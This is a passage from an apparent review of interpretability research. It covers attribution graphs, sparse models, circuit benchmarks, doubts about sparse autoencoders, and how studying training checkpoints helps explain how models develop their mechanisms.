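*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) used cross-layer transcoders, in which each feature reads from one layer and can contribute to the feed-forward outputs of that layer and every later one. This shortens explanations because one feature can replace a chain of near-identical features that pass the same information up the layers. It also makes the causal structure less like the original model's. On a prompt about capitals, an ordinary transcoder showed "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" features strengthening each other over several layers, which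 the cross-layer version did not show.

### Attribution graphs

Ameisen and colleagues replace all of a model's feed-forward blocks with transcoder features and call the result a replacement model. For an 18-layer test model, the replacement's most likely next token matched the original's on half of a set of tokens that the original had predicted correctly but not too confidently. To study one prompt, they add the transcoder's errors back as "error nodes" and keep the attention patterns from the original run. These steps guarantee that the outputs match exactly, so the match is not evidence that the two models work the same way.

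With the attention patterns fixed, the influence of one feature on another is a simple product. If a source feature $s$ has activation $a_s$ and connects to a target $t$ with weight $w_{s \to t}$, then

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\, w_{s \to t}.$$

If a feature has activation 3 and its connection to a target has weight 0.5, it contributes 1.5 to the target's input. The sum of all such contributions is the target's input before its threshold applies. An attribution graph shows these contributions for one prompt, from the input tokens to the output. Even a short prompt can produce millions of connections, so Ameisen and colleagues remove the least influential ones. This cuts the number of nodes about tenfold and loses about a fifth of the explained behaviour. They then group similar features by hand.

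*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic had released in October 2024, using a transcoder with 30 million features. One prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, and the model answered "Austin". The graph contained two routes to this answer. In one, "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, which combined with "capital" features to promote "Austin". This is consistent with the model working out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalling the capital of Texas. The other was a direct connection from "Dallas" to "Austin", consistent with a learned association between the two cities.

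The graph describes the replacement model, so Lindsey and colleagues tested the account on Claude itself. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but had little effect on the features for naming a capital, and the model named other state capitals. When they suppressed "Texas" and activated the "California" features they had found with a prompt about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". This is effectively an interchange intervention. It is strong evidence for the intermediate step because the model had to combine the inserted state with the rest of the original question to give that answer.

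Lindsey and colleagues say the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published successful cases. Even in those, they believe they found only a small part of the mechanism. One common reason for failure is that the method takes attention patterns as given. Ameisen and colleagues tried a prompt that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends in "Aunt". The graph showed that Claude 3.5 Haiku predicted "Sally" because the name had appeared earlier, but not why the model attended to it. Older work on induction heads had explained that attention, so the newer method does worse on this behaviour.

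The replacement model may also respond differently from the original when researchers disturb it. Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes to both models. One layer later, the effects pointed in similar directions (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction), but the discrepancies grew considerably over later layers. Long chains in these graphs therefore need more checking than short ones.

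### Models built to be easier to read

SAEs and transcoders add a layer of interpretation that may be wrong. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, avoided that layer by training models whose weights are mostly zero. After each training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In their sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Each neuron then has few connections, which makes the model less likely to spread a concept across many neurons.

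They trained these models on Python code and tested them on 20 simple tasks with two possible answers. For each task they looked for a circuit, the smallest set of nodes that could still do the task with all other nodes fixed at their average values. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary, dense models with similar overall loss. Removing the circuits severely damaged performance, even with the rest of the model intact.

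One task was to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The complete circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections. An early feed-forward layer computes one value that detects an opening quotation mark and another that is positive for double quotes and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first value to find the mark and copies the second to the current position, where it determines the output. This explanation is almost complete, more so than the one for the indirect-object circuit.

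Another circuit determines how many brackets should close a list. It averages a bracket-detecting value over all the text so far and checks whether the average is high enough. This mechanism led Gao and colleagues to a prediction about inputs outside the original task. A long list would dilute the average, so the model should start to treat nested lists as flat. It did, and so did dense models of similar ability.

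Sparser models are easier to interpret, but at a fixed size they are less capable, and Gao and colleagues call them extremely inefficient to train and run. Increasing model size improves the trade-off between capability and interpretability, but the researchers had not managed to keep models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They think sparse models are unlikely ever to match the most capable models. To study existing models, they also trained a sparse model together with "bridges" that translate its activations to and from those of a dense model, and they describe those results as preliminary.

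*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) applies the idea to single weights and reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse models are individually interpretable. This fraction is far larger than in dense models, including the small Pythia model used as a control. The result supports the claim that sparse training changes how models organise their computations, but it does not show that a dense model performing the same task uses the same mechanism.

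### Comparing the methods

Researchers used to judge each new method with their own tasks and measures, which made methods hard to compare. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) introduced a benchmark with fixed data and hidden test sets. Its four tasks are identifying indirect objects, doing arithmetic, answering multiple-choice questions about colours, and answering school science questions.

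One part of MIB tests methods for finding circuits. If $m$ is the logit difference, the faithfulness of a circuit $C$ in a network $N$ is

$$f = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(N) - m(\varnothing)},$$

where $\varnothing$ is the network with every component ablated. With a logit difference of 4 for the full network, 0 for the ablated one and 3 for the circuit, $f$ is 0.75.

Mueller and colleagues noticed that researchers had used faithfulness for two goals. Some wanted to find the components that help a model do a task, while others wanted all the components that affect it, including harmful ones. A circuit that leaves out the negative name movers might do the task better than the full model, so $f$ could be greater than one, which would meet the first goal but not the second. MIB therefore plots $f$ for circuits of many sizes and reports two scores. One is the area under the curve, which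 rewards high performance. The other is the area between the curve and $f = 1$, which penalises any departure from the full model's behaviour.

The best circuit-finding methods were attribution, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of patching every component without running each patch separately, and mask optimisation, which learns which components to keep. The other part of MIB tests whether a method can find the activations that hold a given variable of an algorithm. DAS did best, and SAE features were no better than ordinary neurons. The comparison favours DAS, because researchers train it to find that variable, whereas they train SAEs without specifying it. But the result still counts against the idea that SAEs already provide the right units for causal explanations. SAEs have also had mixed results on practical tasks.

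Other teams have since improved on these results. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that combining several circuit-finding methods helped, as did dropping components whose effects were unstable. Nonlinear methods substantially improved the results for variables. But a more flexible method may also more easily match an algorithm the model doesn't use, just as a flexible probe can learn a property by itself. A high score on such a benchmark shows that an explanation fits, but other explanations might fit equally well.

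### When several explanations fit

Méloux and colleagues tested this possibility in networks small enough to search exhaustively. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A network can compute XOR by checking that at least one input is true and that not both are, or by checking separately for each of the two input combinations that make XOR true. These are different algorithms, so one might expect to be able to tell which one a network uses.

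They found 85 circuits in this network that computed XOR perfectly, with an average of about 536 consistent interpretations each. They also tested two candidate algorithms and found 159 ways to match them to the network's activations with perfect interchange accuracy, including some for each algorithm. In other small networks, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000 as the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons, and no network had exactly one interpretation.

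The problem for circuits is smaller than these numbers suggest. Each of the 85 circuits is sufficient to compute XOR, but several could be overlapping parts of one redundant mechanism. A circuit that left out a route the network also uses would fail Wang and colleagues' completeness test. This argument does not apply to the algorithms, because the competing matches all passed the interchange test.

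Another reply is that XOR has only four possible inputs, so it places few constraints on an explanation. Some evidence supports this. When Méloux and colleagues trained one network on several logical functions at once, the number of explanations fell as functions were added, up to about four. A language model performs far more tasks with one set of weights. But a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones still had 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. Nobody can search a language model exhaustively, so it is unknown how far the problem extends to such models.

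Méloux and colleagues suggest stricter criteria, under which a full causal abstraction would have to account for all of a network's states and researchers would have to justify leaving out any component. They doubt that preferring the simplest explanation would be enough, because simplicity did not single one out in their experiments. They also consider whether an explanation needs to be unique. Physicists accept two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different underlying quantities but make the same predictions. When critics argued that DAS can work by activating normally dormant pathways, its defenders replied in part that the resulting explanations still allow prediction and control. That is a good answer for someone who wants to control a model, but in giving it the defenders concede that the explanation may not describe what the model normally does.

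### Whether sparse features belong to the model

SAEs face a related objection. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on Pythia models and on untrained copies with random weights. A language model wrote an explanation of each feature and was scored on how well it could use that explanation to identify where the feature was active. In many settings, especially in the larger models, the scores were similar for trained and random networks. A high score therefore doesn't show that a feature comes from anything the model learned.

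The likely reason is that text itself has a sparse structure, which even a random network partly preserves. Heap and colleagues also found a difference that the scores did not reflect. Features in random networks mostly responded to one or a few particular tokens at every depth, while features in the later layers of trained networks responded to a wider range of tokens, as one would expect if they represented more abstract properties. So the experiment discredits a common way of evaluating SAEs, but not necessarily every feature they find.

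Korznikov and colleagues got a worse result with artificial data, whose true features they knew. They generated vectors of 100 numbers from 3,200 features, with about 20 active at a time, some far more often than others. Four types of SAE captured 71% of the variation in the data, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the features, mostly those active most often, and the TopK version recovered 43%. Accurate reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the right features.

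They then trained SAEs on real language models, holding some of each SAE's components at, or close to, their random starting values. These SAEs did nearly as well as normal ones on automatic interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and equally well on a test of editing the model's knowledge (0.73 against 0.72). The rest of each SAE could still learn, so its features were not simply random. But the editing result limits how much support interventions like the Texas and California swap give SAEs. Such a swap shows that the chosen features carry information the model uses, but it can't show that they are the units in which the model computes.

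Even an ordinary SAE's features depend partly on its random starting point. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same data from Llama 3 8B and changed only the random seed. In one case, SAEs with about 131,000 features had only 30% of them in common across seeds. Standard SAEs were more consistent than TopK ones, although TopK did best at recovering the known features in Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE is a useful way to divide up activations but should not be treated as a complete list of the features a model uses. A defender could reply that a model has more features than any one SAE can hold, so each run finds a different sample of real ones. Even so, a researcher who finds no feature for a concept in one SAE cannot conclude that the model does not represent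 it.

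## Why a model's training history may be needed to explain it

All the tests described so far start from a finished model. The developmental question is why the model came to compute the way it does. That includes when a circuit formed and what it depended on. Kendiukhov (2025), in *A Review of Developmental Interpretability in Large Language Models*, also asks which other circuits it competed with and replaced.

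Some researchers make a stronger claim, which is that people who ignore a model's training will misunderstand the finished model.

### The case for studying training

Naomi Saphra, who later co-wrote *Mechanistic?*, made this claim in *Interpretability Creationism*, a 2023 essay in The Gradient. The title refers to methods that examine only a model's final state and ignore how it changed during training. Saphra compares them to natural history before Darwin. Europeans long believed that a bird feeding a cuckoo chick was showing hospitality to an honoured guest. The cuckoo's exploitation of the bird was hard to recognise without considering how the cuckoo's behaviour had evolved. Similarly, researchers who find a tidy structure in a network may invent a purpose for it.

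Biology suggests several other reasons why a structure might exist. It may be vestigial, like the human tailbone, which has lost its original function. It may have made a later structure possible, as simple light sensing did for the complex eye. It may have competed with another trait, as when animals with a keen sense of smell come to rely less on sight. Or it may be a side effect that never had a function. Saphra advises repeating any analysis of a finished model on several checkpoints from earlier in training.

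In a project on text classifiers that Saphra describes, training runs that differed only in their random seed produced clusters of models that generalised differently. The researchers suspected that runs became trapped in different regions of weight space, but one cluster might have contained just the slower runs. They looked at checkpoints and found that models near the centre of a cluster became more firmly attached to it as training went on, although some other models moved to the better cluster. They could not have ruled out the difference in speed from the final models alone.

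Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Developmental Interpretability*, proposed a narrower programme and credited Saphra with much the same basic idea. They study how structure forms through phase transitions, short periods of training when a model changes quickly. They hope to explain the finished network one transition at a time, much as developmental biologists explain an organism through the main steps from the embryo. Safety evaluators could also use this approach to find out when a structural change happened and which weights it involved. Ideally, developers could stop a run before a dangerous capability formed.

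Their mathematics comes from singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe founded. The theory also supplies the local learning coefficient, a measure of a model's effective complexity. It describes an idealised learner that keeps a probability distribution over all possible weights and updates it as data arrives. For neural networks, this distribution can jump to a region of weights with a better balance between accuracy and complexity. Ordinary training follows a single set of weights, so it has no such distribution. Hoogland and colleagues conjecture that most sudden changes seen in training correspond to these jumps, but they acknowledge that the exact relationship is unknown.

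Hoogland and colleagues also list ways the programme could fail. Most structures might form gradually, or transitions might be too frequent for anyone to sort through. Each transition might involve most of the network, or the structures might be too isolated from one another to explain the network as a whole. Vanessa Kosoy later reviewed the agenda and called it one of the most interesting in AI alignment, but was not convinced that it should centre on phase transitions. Kosoy would have put more emphasis on explaining how networks generalise. If most structures do form gradually, Hoogland and colleagues can no longer organise their programme around transitions, but Saphra's argument still holds, because it only requires researchers to look at earlier checkpoints.

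Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) make the broadest case for studying training history in *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, a position paper that also criticises researchers for studying circuits in a single model. The title borrows a film-making phrase for leaving a problem until after the shoot. The paper's example is DALL-E 2, an image generator that drew mostly white men when people asked for a CEO. OpenAI secretly added words such as "Black" or "female" to users' prompts, which made the pictures more varied but left the model's bias in place. Biderman and colleagues would ask why the model developed the bias. They add that an account of a training process can apply to every model the process produces, whereas an account of one set of weights may apply only to that model.

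### The argument and its weak point

The argument about misunderstanding finished models has three premises:

1. Some structures in a finished model are leftovers or side effects of training, and the model does not rely on them.
2. Researchers who examine only the finished model cannot tell these structures from working parts.
3. Researchers who have the training record can.

If all three are true, researchers need the training record to know which structures explain a model's behaviour.

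Saphra argues that removing a structure from the finished model can be a misleading test of whether it matters, because removal gives the rest of the network unfamiliar inputs. *Sudden Drops in the Loss* (Chen, Shwartz-Ziv et al., 2023) describes how this could make a vestigial structure look important. Other components may have learned to cancel its output, so the network performs worse when that output disappears. Removal can also make a working part look unimportant, as when backup heads took over from the name movers in GPT-2 Small.

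Two sets of experiments test the premises, one on neurons in image classifiers and the other on grammar in a language model.

### Class-selective neurons

Networks that classify images usually contain neurons that respond much more strongly to one class of image than to the others. These neurons are easy to describe, so researchers have often used them to explain what a network is doing. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity considered harmful*, measured the selectivity of a neuron as

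$$SI = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{-\max}},$$

where $\mu_{\max}$ is its average activation on its favourite class and $\mu_{-\max}$ is its average on all the others. (They also add a tiny constant to avoid dividing by zero.) A neuron that averages 3 on cats and 1 on everything else has a selectivity of 0.5. One that responds equally to every class scores 0, and one that responds only to cats scores 1.

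Ablation can test what happens when a selective neuron is removed from a network that developed with it, but not whether the network needed to learn selective neurons at all. To test that, Leavitt and Morcos added a term to the training loss that penalised or rewarded average selectivity, and trained 20 networks at each setting.

In Leavitt and Morcos's experiments, ResNet18 had a mean selectivity of 0.35 and a test accuracy of 51.57% after ordinary training. A moderate penalty on selectivity cut it to 0.22 and raised accuracy to 53.60%. A stronger penalty cut selectivity to 0.12 and left accuracy about the same as after ordinary training. Rewarding selectivity reduced accuracy at every strength they tried, and a strong reward reduced it to about 25%. In two other networks, a penalty did not improve accuracy, but it removed most of the selectivity with little loss. Leavitt and Morcos also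 checked that the selectivity had not simply shifted into combinations of neurons.

It is odd that networks learn so many selective neurons if they can do as well or better with fewer. Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues (2023), in *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training*, looked for the reason in the training history of a larger classifier, ResNet-50. They trained it for 90 epochs, or passes through the training images. Selectivity rose sharply in the first epoch. It then fell over the next few epochs and settled at a lower level in the early and middle layers, but stayed high in the last layers, which have to separate the classes.

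Ranadive and colleagues removed the most selective neurons at different points in training. In the early and middle layers, this generally did more harm in the first epochs than later. They then trained new networks with a strong penalty on selectivity in those layers. Networks penalized from the start learned much less well and had not caught up after 60 epochs, but networks did almost as well as usual if the penalty began after the first epoch or later.

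Ranadive and colleagues conclude that the selective neurons in these layers are left over from a brief period when training depended on them. The evidence that they are left over is good, but "depended" may be too strong. When the penalty was applied for only the first four epochs, the network recovered its lost accuracy by epoch 20, so the early burst of selectivity probably speeds up learning but isn't essential to the final accuracy. The penalty that did harm was also much stronger than the one that gave Leavitt and Morcos the best accuracy. At that milder strength, Ranadive and colleagues saw little effect either way, so the two studies do not conflict.

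This case supports the premise that training leaves unneeded structures behind, but it counts against the premise that nobody can identify them in a finished model. Researchers had already found that removing selective neurons from the early and middle layers of trained networks did less harm than removing random ones, and Ranadive and colleagues confirmed this in their own networks. The training history explained why the neurons were there. Biderman and colleagues reasonably cite the case as a warning against explaining networks by their most readable neurons, though both studies used only image classifiers.

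### Syntactic attention in BERT

Chen and colleagues studied a structure in BERT whose importance was much harder to judge from finished models. BERT learns by filling in hidden words, using the text on both sides. Some of its attention heads track grammatical relations. One may link verbs to their objects, for example, and another nouns to their adjectives. Chen and colleagues call this syntactic attention structure. To measure it, they chose the best head for each relation and counted how often its strongest attention link joined the correct pair of words.

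The evidence from finished models was mixed. Earlier researchers had found that removing specialised attention heads harmed performance more than removing other heads. But when Chen and colleagues compared 25 BERT models trained with different random seeds, those with more syntactic attention were no better at grammar.

They then trained their own models and tracked them closely during training. To test the models' grammar, they used BLiMP, a set of sentence pairs such as "These patients do respect themselves" and "These patients do respect himself". A model is correct if it gives the acceptable sentence the higher probability, so guessing would score 50%. In all three ordinary runs, the loss dropped steeply between about 20,000 and 30,000 training steps. Syntactic attention jumped at the start of this drop and soon levelled off. Grammar scores rose sharply just afterwards, while the loss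 was still falling.

This order suggests that the attention structure made the grammar possible, but something else could have caused both. Chen and colleagues therefore changed the training loss to

$$L = L_{\mathrm{MLM}} + \lambda \sum_{i,j} \gamma(x_i, x_j),$$

where $L_{\mathrm{MLM}}$ is BERT's usual loss, the sum runs over pairs of grammatically connected words, and $\gamma$ is the strongest attention that any head pays between the two. A positive $\lambda$ suppresses the structure and a negative one promotes it. They trained three models with different seeds for each condition and reported these averages:

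| Syntactic attention | Loss, 100,000 steps | Grammar, 100,000 steps | Loss, 300,000 steps | Grammar, 300,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left alone | 1.77 | 74% | 1.55 | 75% |
| Promoted throughout | 2.39 | 74% | 2.17 | 77% |
| Suppressed throughout | 2.02 | 67% | 1.76 | 62% |
| Suppressed for the first 3,000 steps | 1.75 | 75% | 1.55 | 76% |

Suppressing the structure prevented the sudden rise in grammar scores. When Chen and colleagues shifted the timing of the jump in syntactic attention, the rise still followed it. They describe the structure as necessary for grammatical ability, which is true of the usual level of ability, though the suppressed models still did better than chance. Promoting the structure made the loss much worse but barely changed grammar scores, perhaps because the structure only has to reach some threshold. That could also explain why its strength did not predict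 grammar scores across the 25 finished models.

The penalty may have affected more than Chen and colleagues intended. Grammatically connected words are often close together, and the suppressed models also attended less to nearby words in general. Chen and colleagues accept that the real cause could be something closely tied to syntactic attention rather than syntactic attention itself.

Even if Chen and colleagues identified the right cause, their experiment shows what BERT needs in order to learn grammar, which may differ from what it uses once it has learned. The attention structure could have been needed only during learning, as the selective neurons may have been. Chen and colleagues suppressed the structure either throughout training or only at the beginning. To test whether BERT still needs it after learning grammar, researchers could start suppressing it only then, as Ranadive and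 colleagues did with selectivity.

Chen and colleagues suppressed syntactic attention early in training to test whether it competes with other useful strategies. The suppressed models' loss began to fall quickly at about 6,000 steps, earlier than in ordinary models, apparently because they made more use of distant words. Ending the suppression before that point led to slightly better models at 100,000 steps. Ending it during the transition gave the worst results, and after longer suppression, syntactic attention never showed its usual jump. The benefit of brief suppression was small, and Chen and colleagues had picked the 3,000-step version because it had the lowest loss at 100,000 steps. By 300,000 steps, the difference was no longer significant.

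BERT is a better example than the image classifiers of a structure that researchers could not judge from finished models alone. But in both cases the record of ordinary training only suggested an explanation, and researchers had to retrain the models under altered conditions to test it. The third premise is therefore too strong if "training record" means a set of checkpoints. Saphra accepts this point about causal claims and compares testing them to research on antibiotic resistance, in which scientists have to expose bacteria to antibiotics deliberately.

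### Predicting, intervening in and designing training

The modest version of the developmental aim is to describe how a structure developed. Biderman and colleagues have a more ambitious aim, a theory of training, and they propose three abilities as signs of progress towards one.

The first is to predict a property of a model before training ends, and ideally before it begins. Developers can already do this for the loss, using scaling laws that relate it to a model's size and computing budget. Other properties, such as what a model memorises, are harder to predict. The developers of Pythia predicted that models would be more likely to memorise text they met later in training. Their first experiments found no effect of order, but later studies with better methods confirmed the prediction. Nobody can yet reliably forecast, without training a large model, which passages it will memorise.

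The next aim is to intervene when a training run is heading towards an undesirable result, for example by changing the data before a model memorises private information. The most demanding aim is to choose a model's properties in advance and design a training procedure that produces them. Biderman and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with an image generator that should show women in each profession in the proportions found in official employment statistics. Matching the proportion of women in the training data to the target does not achieve this, and no known training method does.

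There are early results in much smaller settings. In *Patterning* (2026), researchers sped up or delayed the formation of a small language model's induction circuit by changing how much weight its training gave to different data. They could also select which of two algorithms a network learned in an artificial bracket-balancing task. They made each change once, at the start of training, and have not yet developed a version that adjusts the data as training proceeds.

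Someone could acquire any of these abilities without understanding much. A curve fitted to past training runs may predict the next one, and a search over enough recipes may find one that works. Biderman and colleagues therefore treat the abilities as necessary for understanding but not proof of it. By the same standard, the experiments on selectivity and syntactic attention are valuable mainly as tests of explanations, even though they did little to improve the models.

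### Two neighbouring questions

Data attribution looks for the training examples most responsible for a particular behaviour of a trained model. Barez and colleagues cover it in a separate chapter from learning dynamics. The examples it finds do not necessarily show what formed inside the model or in what order. For instance, Chen and colleagues changed when BERT acquired syntactic attention by altering the loss, without changing the training text.

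Biderman and colleagues point out that attribution covers two questions. One is what a training example would contribute if researchers reshuffled the data and retrained the model. The other is what the example contributed to this particular model, given the actual order of training. The answers can differ because later data has more influence. The second question is closer to the developmental one, since both depend on the order of events.

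Other researchers compare how models and people learn. In the *Proceedings of the 1st Workshop on Computational Developmental Linguistics* (2026), Lundqvist, Kurfali and Sjons tested whether GPT-2 acquires Swedish grammar in the order that a theory of second-language learning predicts for people. It did not, but the order was similar across the models they fine-tuned, and the frequency of words and short phrases could explain it. This result counts against a resemblance to human learners, but researchers can still study regularities in how models develop without assuming that models learn as children or adults do.

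### Objections and replies

One objection is that people can explain a mechanism without knowing its history. Two models with the same weights would compute the same outputs in the same way, even if they were trained differently, so a model's history cannot be part of the answer to the mechanistic question. The research on indirect objects in GPT-2 Small supports this, because it identified a circuit and predicted new errors without using training checkpoints. Saphra also concedes that some claims need no training history, such as that a neuron responds to a certain property.

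This objection shows that not every explanation must include a history, but history can still be useful evidence. When tests on the finished model are ambiguous, as they were for syntactic attention, new training runs can separate hypotheses that fit the final weights equally well. Some claims are also about development itself. Researchers studying indirect objects guessed that GPT-2 Small had backup heads because of dropout. Training similar models with and without dropout could settle this, which no test on the finished weights could do. In *How a model got its weights*, Trott takes a middle position, treating causal history as one source of support among several and recommending pluralism about the right level of explanation.

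Biderman and colleagues cite cases in which different random seeds led models to different mechanisms and different ways of generalising. They still reject the sceptics' further objection that training is too random for a theory, because other sciences, such as genetics and thermodynamics, successfully use statistics to study random processes. A theory of training might predict how often a mechanism will form without predicting whether it will form in a given run.

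Some regularities do hold across seeds. Trott describes a study by Fehlauer and colleagues (2025) of models trained on the same data in the same order but from different random starting weights. The models' predictions quickly became more alike, then diverged, then slowly converged again. Trott found similar patterns in several specific behaviours. These findings give some support to the reply to the sceptics, but a pattern in the models' similarity is still far from a theory of what they learn.

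In practice, the records needed to study a model's training are rarely public. Saphra says that checking several checkpoints takes very little extra effort, but this is true only if someone has saved and released them. Public collections are growing. *LensLapse* (Okada, Sakai and Watanabe, 2026) presents a tool for exploring checkpoints from five model families and three multilingual suites. But the available checkpoints may be too far apart to answer a particular question. Only five of the 25 BERT models that Chen and colleagues compared came with intermediate checkpoints, and these were too widely spaced to show exactly when syntactic attention appeared.

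Researchers can train their own models, as Chen and colleagues did, but few can afford to train one at the scale of a leading commercial system. The rest have to hope that what they learn from small models also applies to large ones. The studies Trott describes give some reason for caution, because the late convergence between seeds was clearest in the larger models, while smaller ones showed less of it or converged more slowly.

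## How researchers measure development during training

Researchers measure a model's development in two main ways. The first is to apply tools designed for finished models, such as circuit analysis and sparse autoencoders, to successive checkpoints. The second is to track changes in the shape of the loss surface (the loss as a function of all the model's weights) around the model's current weights as training proceeds. The first usually gives results that are easier to interpret, while the second requires fewer guesses about what the model will learn.

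### Checkpoint suites

Most of this work relies on a few public collections of model checkpoints. Pythia has models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on a corpus called the Pile. Its developers saved 154 checkpoints of each main model: one at the start, one after each of steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and one every 1,000 steps from step 1,000 to step 143,000. Each step covers about 2.1 million tokens, so a full run covers about 300 billion. A companion collection, PolyPythias, adds nine runs with different random seeds for each of the five smallest sizes. OLMo, another open family, includes a much longer run, with checkpoints of a 1-billion-parameter model up to 3 trillion tokens.

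The spacing of checkpoints limits what researchers can conclude from them. Pythia has no checkpoints between steps 512 and 1,000, a gap of about a billion tokens, so any change in that interval looks sudden, and several important changes happen close to it. Still, Biderman and colleagues cite evidence that a model's own earlier checkpoints are better than smaller, fully trained models at predicting what the final model will memorise.

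### From word frequencies to longer patterns

The simplest thing to track is what a model predicts. A unigram model gives each word a probability equal to its overall frequency, whatever the context. A bigram model predicts from the previous word, and an n-gram model predicts from the previous $n-1$ words. After "She poured the tea into the", a unigram model would rank "the" highest. A bigram model would favour words that often follow "the", such as "first" or "same". A 5-gram model, which uses "the tea into the", might favour "cup".

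Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, compared more than 1,400 checkpoints with n-gram models built from the same training data. They tested both on sentences that did not occur in that data. They trained transformers, Mamba models and RWKV models. In every model family, the correlation between the models' predictions and unigram probabilities peaked first, then the correlation with bigrams, and so on towards 5-grams. As the predictions correlated more with longer n-grams, they correlated less with shorter ones, and this drop was greater in larger models.

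Michaelov and colleagues then tried to predict each model's log-probabilities from a word's frequency, its 5-gram probability and its similarity in meaning to the preceding words. When the influence of frequency peaked, these three quantities explained 86–98% of the variation, depending on the model. After the earliest steps, they always explained at least half, even for the largest models. The fit fell most in the largest Pythia models, while they were also pulling ahead on standard benchmarks. These models had presumably started to use information that the three quantities don't capture.

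The curves were almost identical across seeds. In the models that Michaelov and colleagues trained themselves, log-probabilities from different seeds, and even from different designs, correlated at 0.93 or higher at every checkpoint from step 80 onwards. This is some of the best evidence that part of a model's development is predictable, and Michaelov and colleagues suggest that predicting the next word may be the main cause. But their Mamba and RWKV models were small and were trained on only about 2 billion tokens. Log-probabilities for particular words could also differ between seeds even when the correlation over many thousands of words is high.

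When a model's predictions stop resembling bigrams, the mechanism behind the earlier predictions may still be there. Chang and Bergen (2025), in *Bigram Subnetworks*, looked for the part of a model that could make bigram predictions by itself. They kept the model's weights fixed and trained a mask that set most of them to zero, so that the rest reproduced bigram probabilities as closely as possible. About 10 million weights were enough at every model size they tried, and most of these were in feed-forward blocks, especially the first.

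In Pythia 1B, the subnetwork matched bigrams best at about step 4,000, more than 2,000 steps after the full model was most bigram-like. It remained at the end of training but was less compact. Chang and Bergen estimated that the best 500,000 weights would reach a correlation of 0.949 with bigrams at step 4,000 but only 0.919 at step 143,000. They suggest the model may have partly reused these weights for subtler predictions.

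Training a mask has the same weakness as training a flexible probe, because the mask can learn the answer. Chang and Bergen found bigram subnetworks even in models with random weights, though these matched bigrams less well. Removing the subnetwork from a fully trained model severely damaged its predictions, which suggests that the model relies on those weights, although they may also have other functions.

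### Circuits that outlast their parts

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024), Tigges, Hanna and colleagues searched for circuits throughout the training of Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. They used four simple tasks, including the indirect-object task from the research on GPT-2 Small and one that involved choosing a plausible end year for a war that began in 1732. At each checkpoint, they looked for the smallest circuit that achieved at least 80% of the model's performance.

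The relevant attention heads appeared after similar amounts of text in models of different sizes. Induction heads usually emerged soon after 2 billion tokens, and name movers, which copy the right name to the output, between 2 and 8 billion. Performance on the tasks improved at about the same times. Larger models learned faster only up to a point. On the indirect-object task, models with 6.9 and 12 billion parameters learned more slowly than those with 410 million to 2.8 billion.

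Individual heads often changed roles. In Pythia-160M, one head became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at about 30 billion. Another head promoted the next item in a sequence, such as "12" after "11". It lost this function towards the end of training, just as a head in a different layer was taking it up. The model's performance stayed roughly the same.

Tigges and colleagues tested whether the algorithm changed along with the heads. They identified the three main steps of the indirect-object circuit at the end of training, then used path patching to measure how much each step mattered at earlier checkpoints. These measures stayed fairly steady once the circuit had formed, so the algorithm persisted even as the heads carrying it out changed. The heads that directly produce the answer accounted for more than 70% of the effect measured at that step.

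The algorithm was also similar across sizes, although Pythia-160M, unlike the larger models, did not use duplicate-token heads. The heads that lower the scores of names already in the text had worked against the right answer in GPT-2 Small, but in Pythia they helped by lowering the score of the repeated name.

This test works backwards from the final algorithm, so it could miss an earlier mechanism that was later replaced. All the models also learned from the same corpus, which may be why they acquired the same abilities at similar times. Tigges and colleagues think that harder tasks, which allow more possible algorithms, could well show different trends. Factual knowledge may be one such case. Kendiukhov describes research in which models learning new facts first formed rough, unstable circuits, and later settled on a layout and made it more efficient.

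### Following features from one checkpoint to the next

Sparse autoencoders are awkward to use on a series of checkpoints. If researchers train one for each checkpoint, they get separate lists of features with no reliable way to match them up. A crosscoder solves this by learning a single list for all the checkpoints at once. For a token $x$, it reads the activations $a^c(x)$ from every checkpoint $c$, computes one shared set of feature strengths $f(x)$, and uses these to rebuild the activations of each checkpoint separately:

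$$f(x) = \sigma\Big(\sum_c W^c_{\mathrm{enc}}\,a^c(x) + b_{\mathrm{enc}}\Big), \qquad \hat{a}^c(x) = W^c_{\mathrm{dec}}\,f(x) + b^c_{\mathrm{dec}}.$$

Each feature has a direction at each checkpoint, given by a column of $W^c_{\mathrm{dec}}$. Training penalises long columns, so a feature that doesn't help reconstruct a checkpoint's activations ends up with a column of almost zero length there. Researchers can plot this length across checkpoints to see when a feature appears, strengthens or fades.

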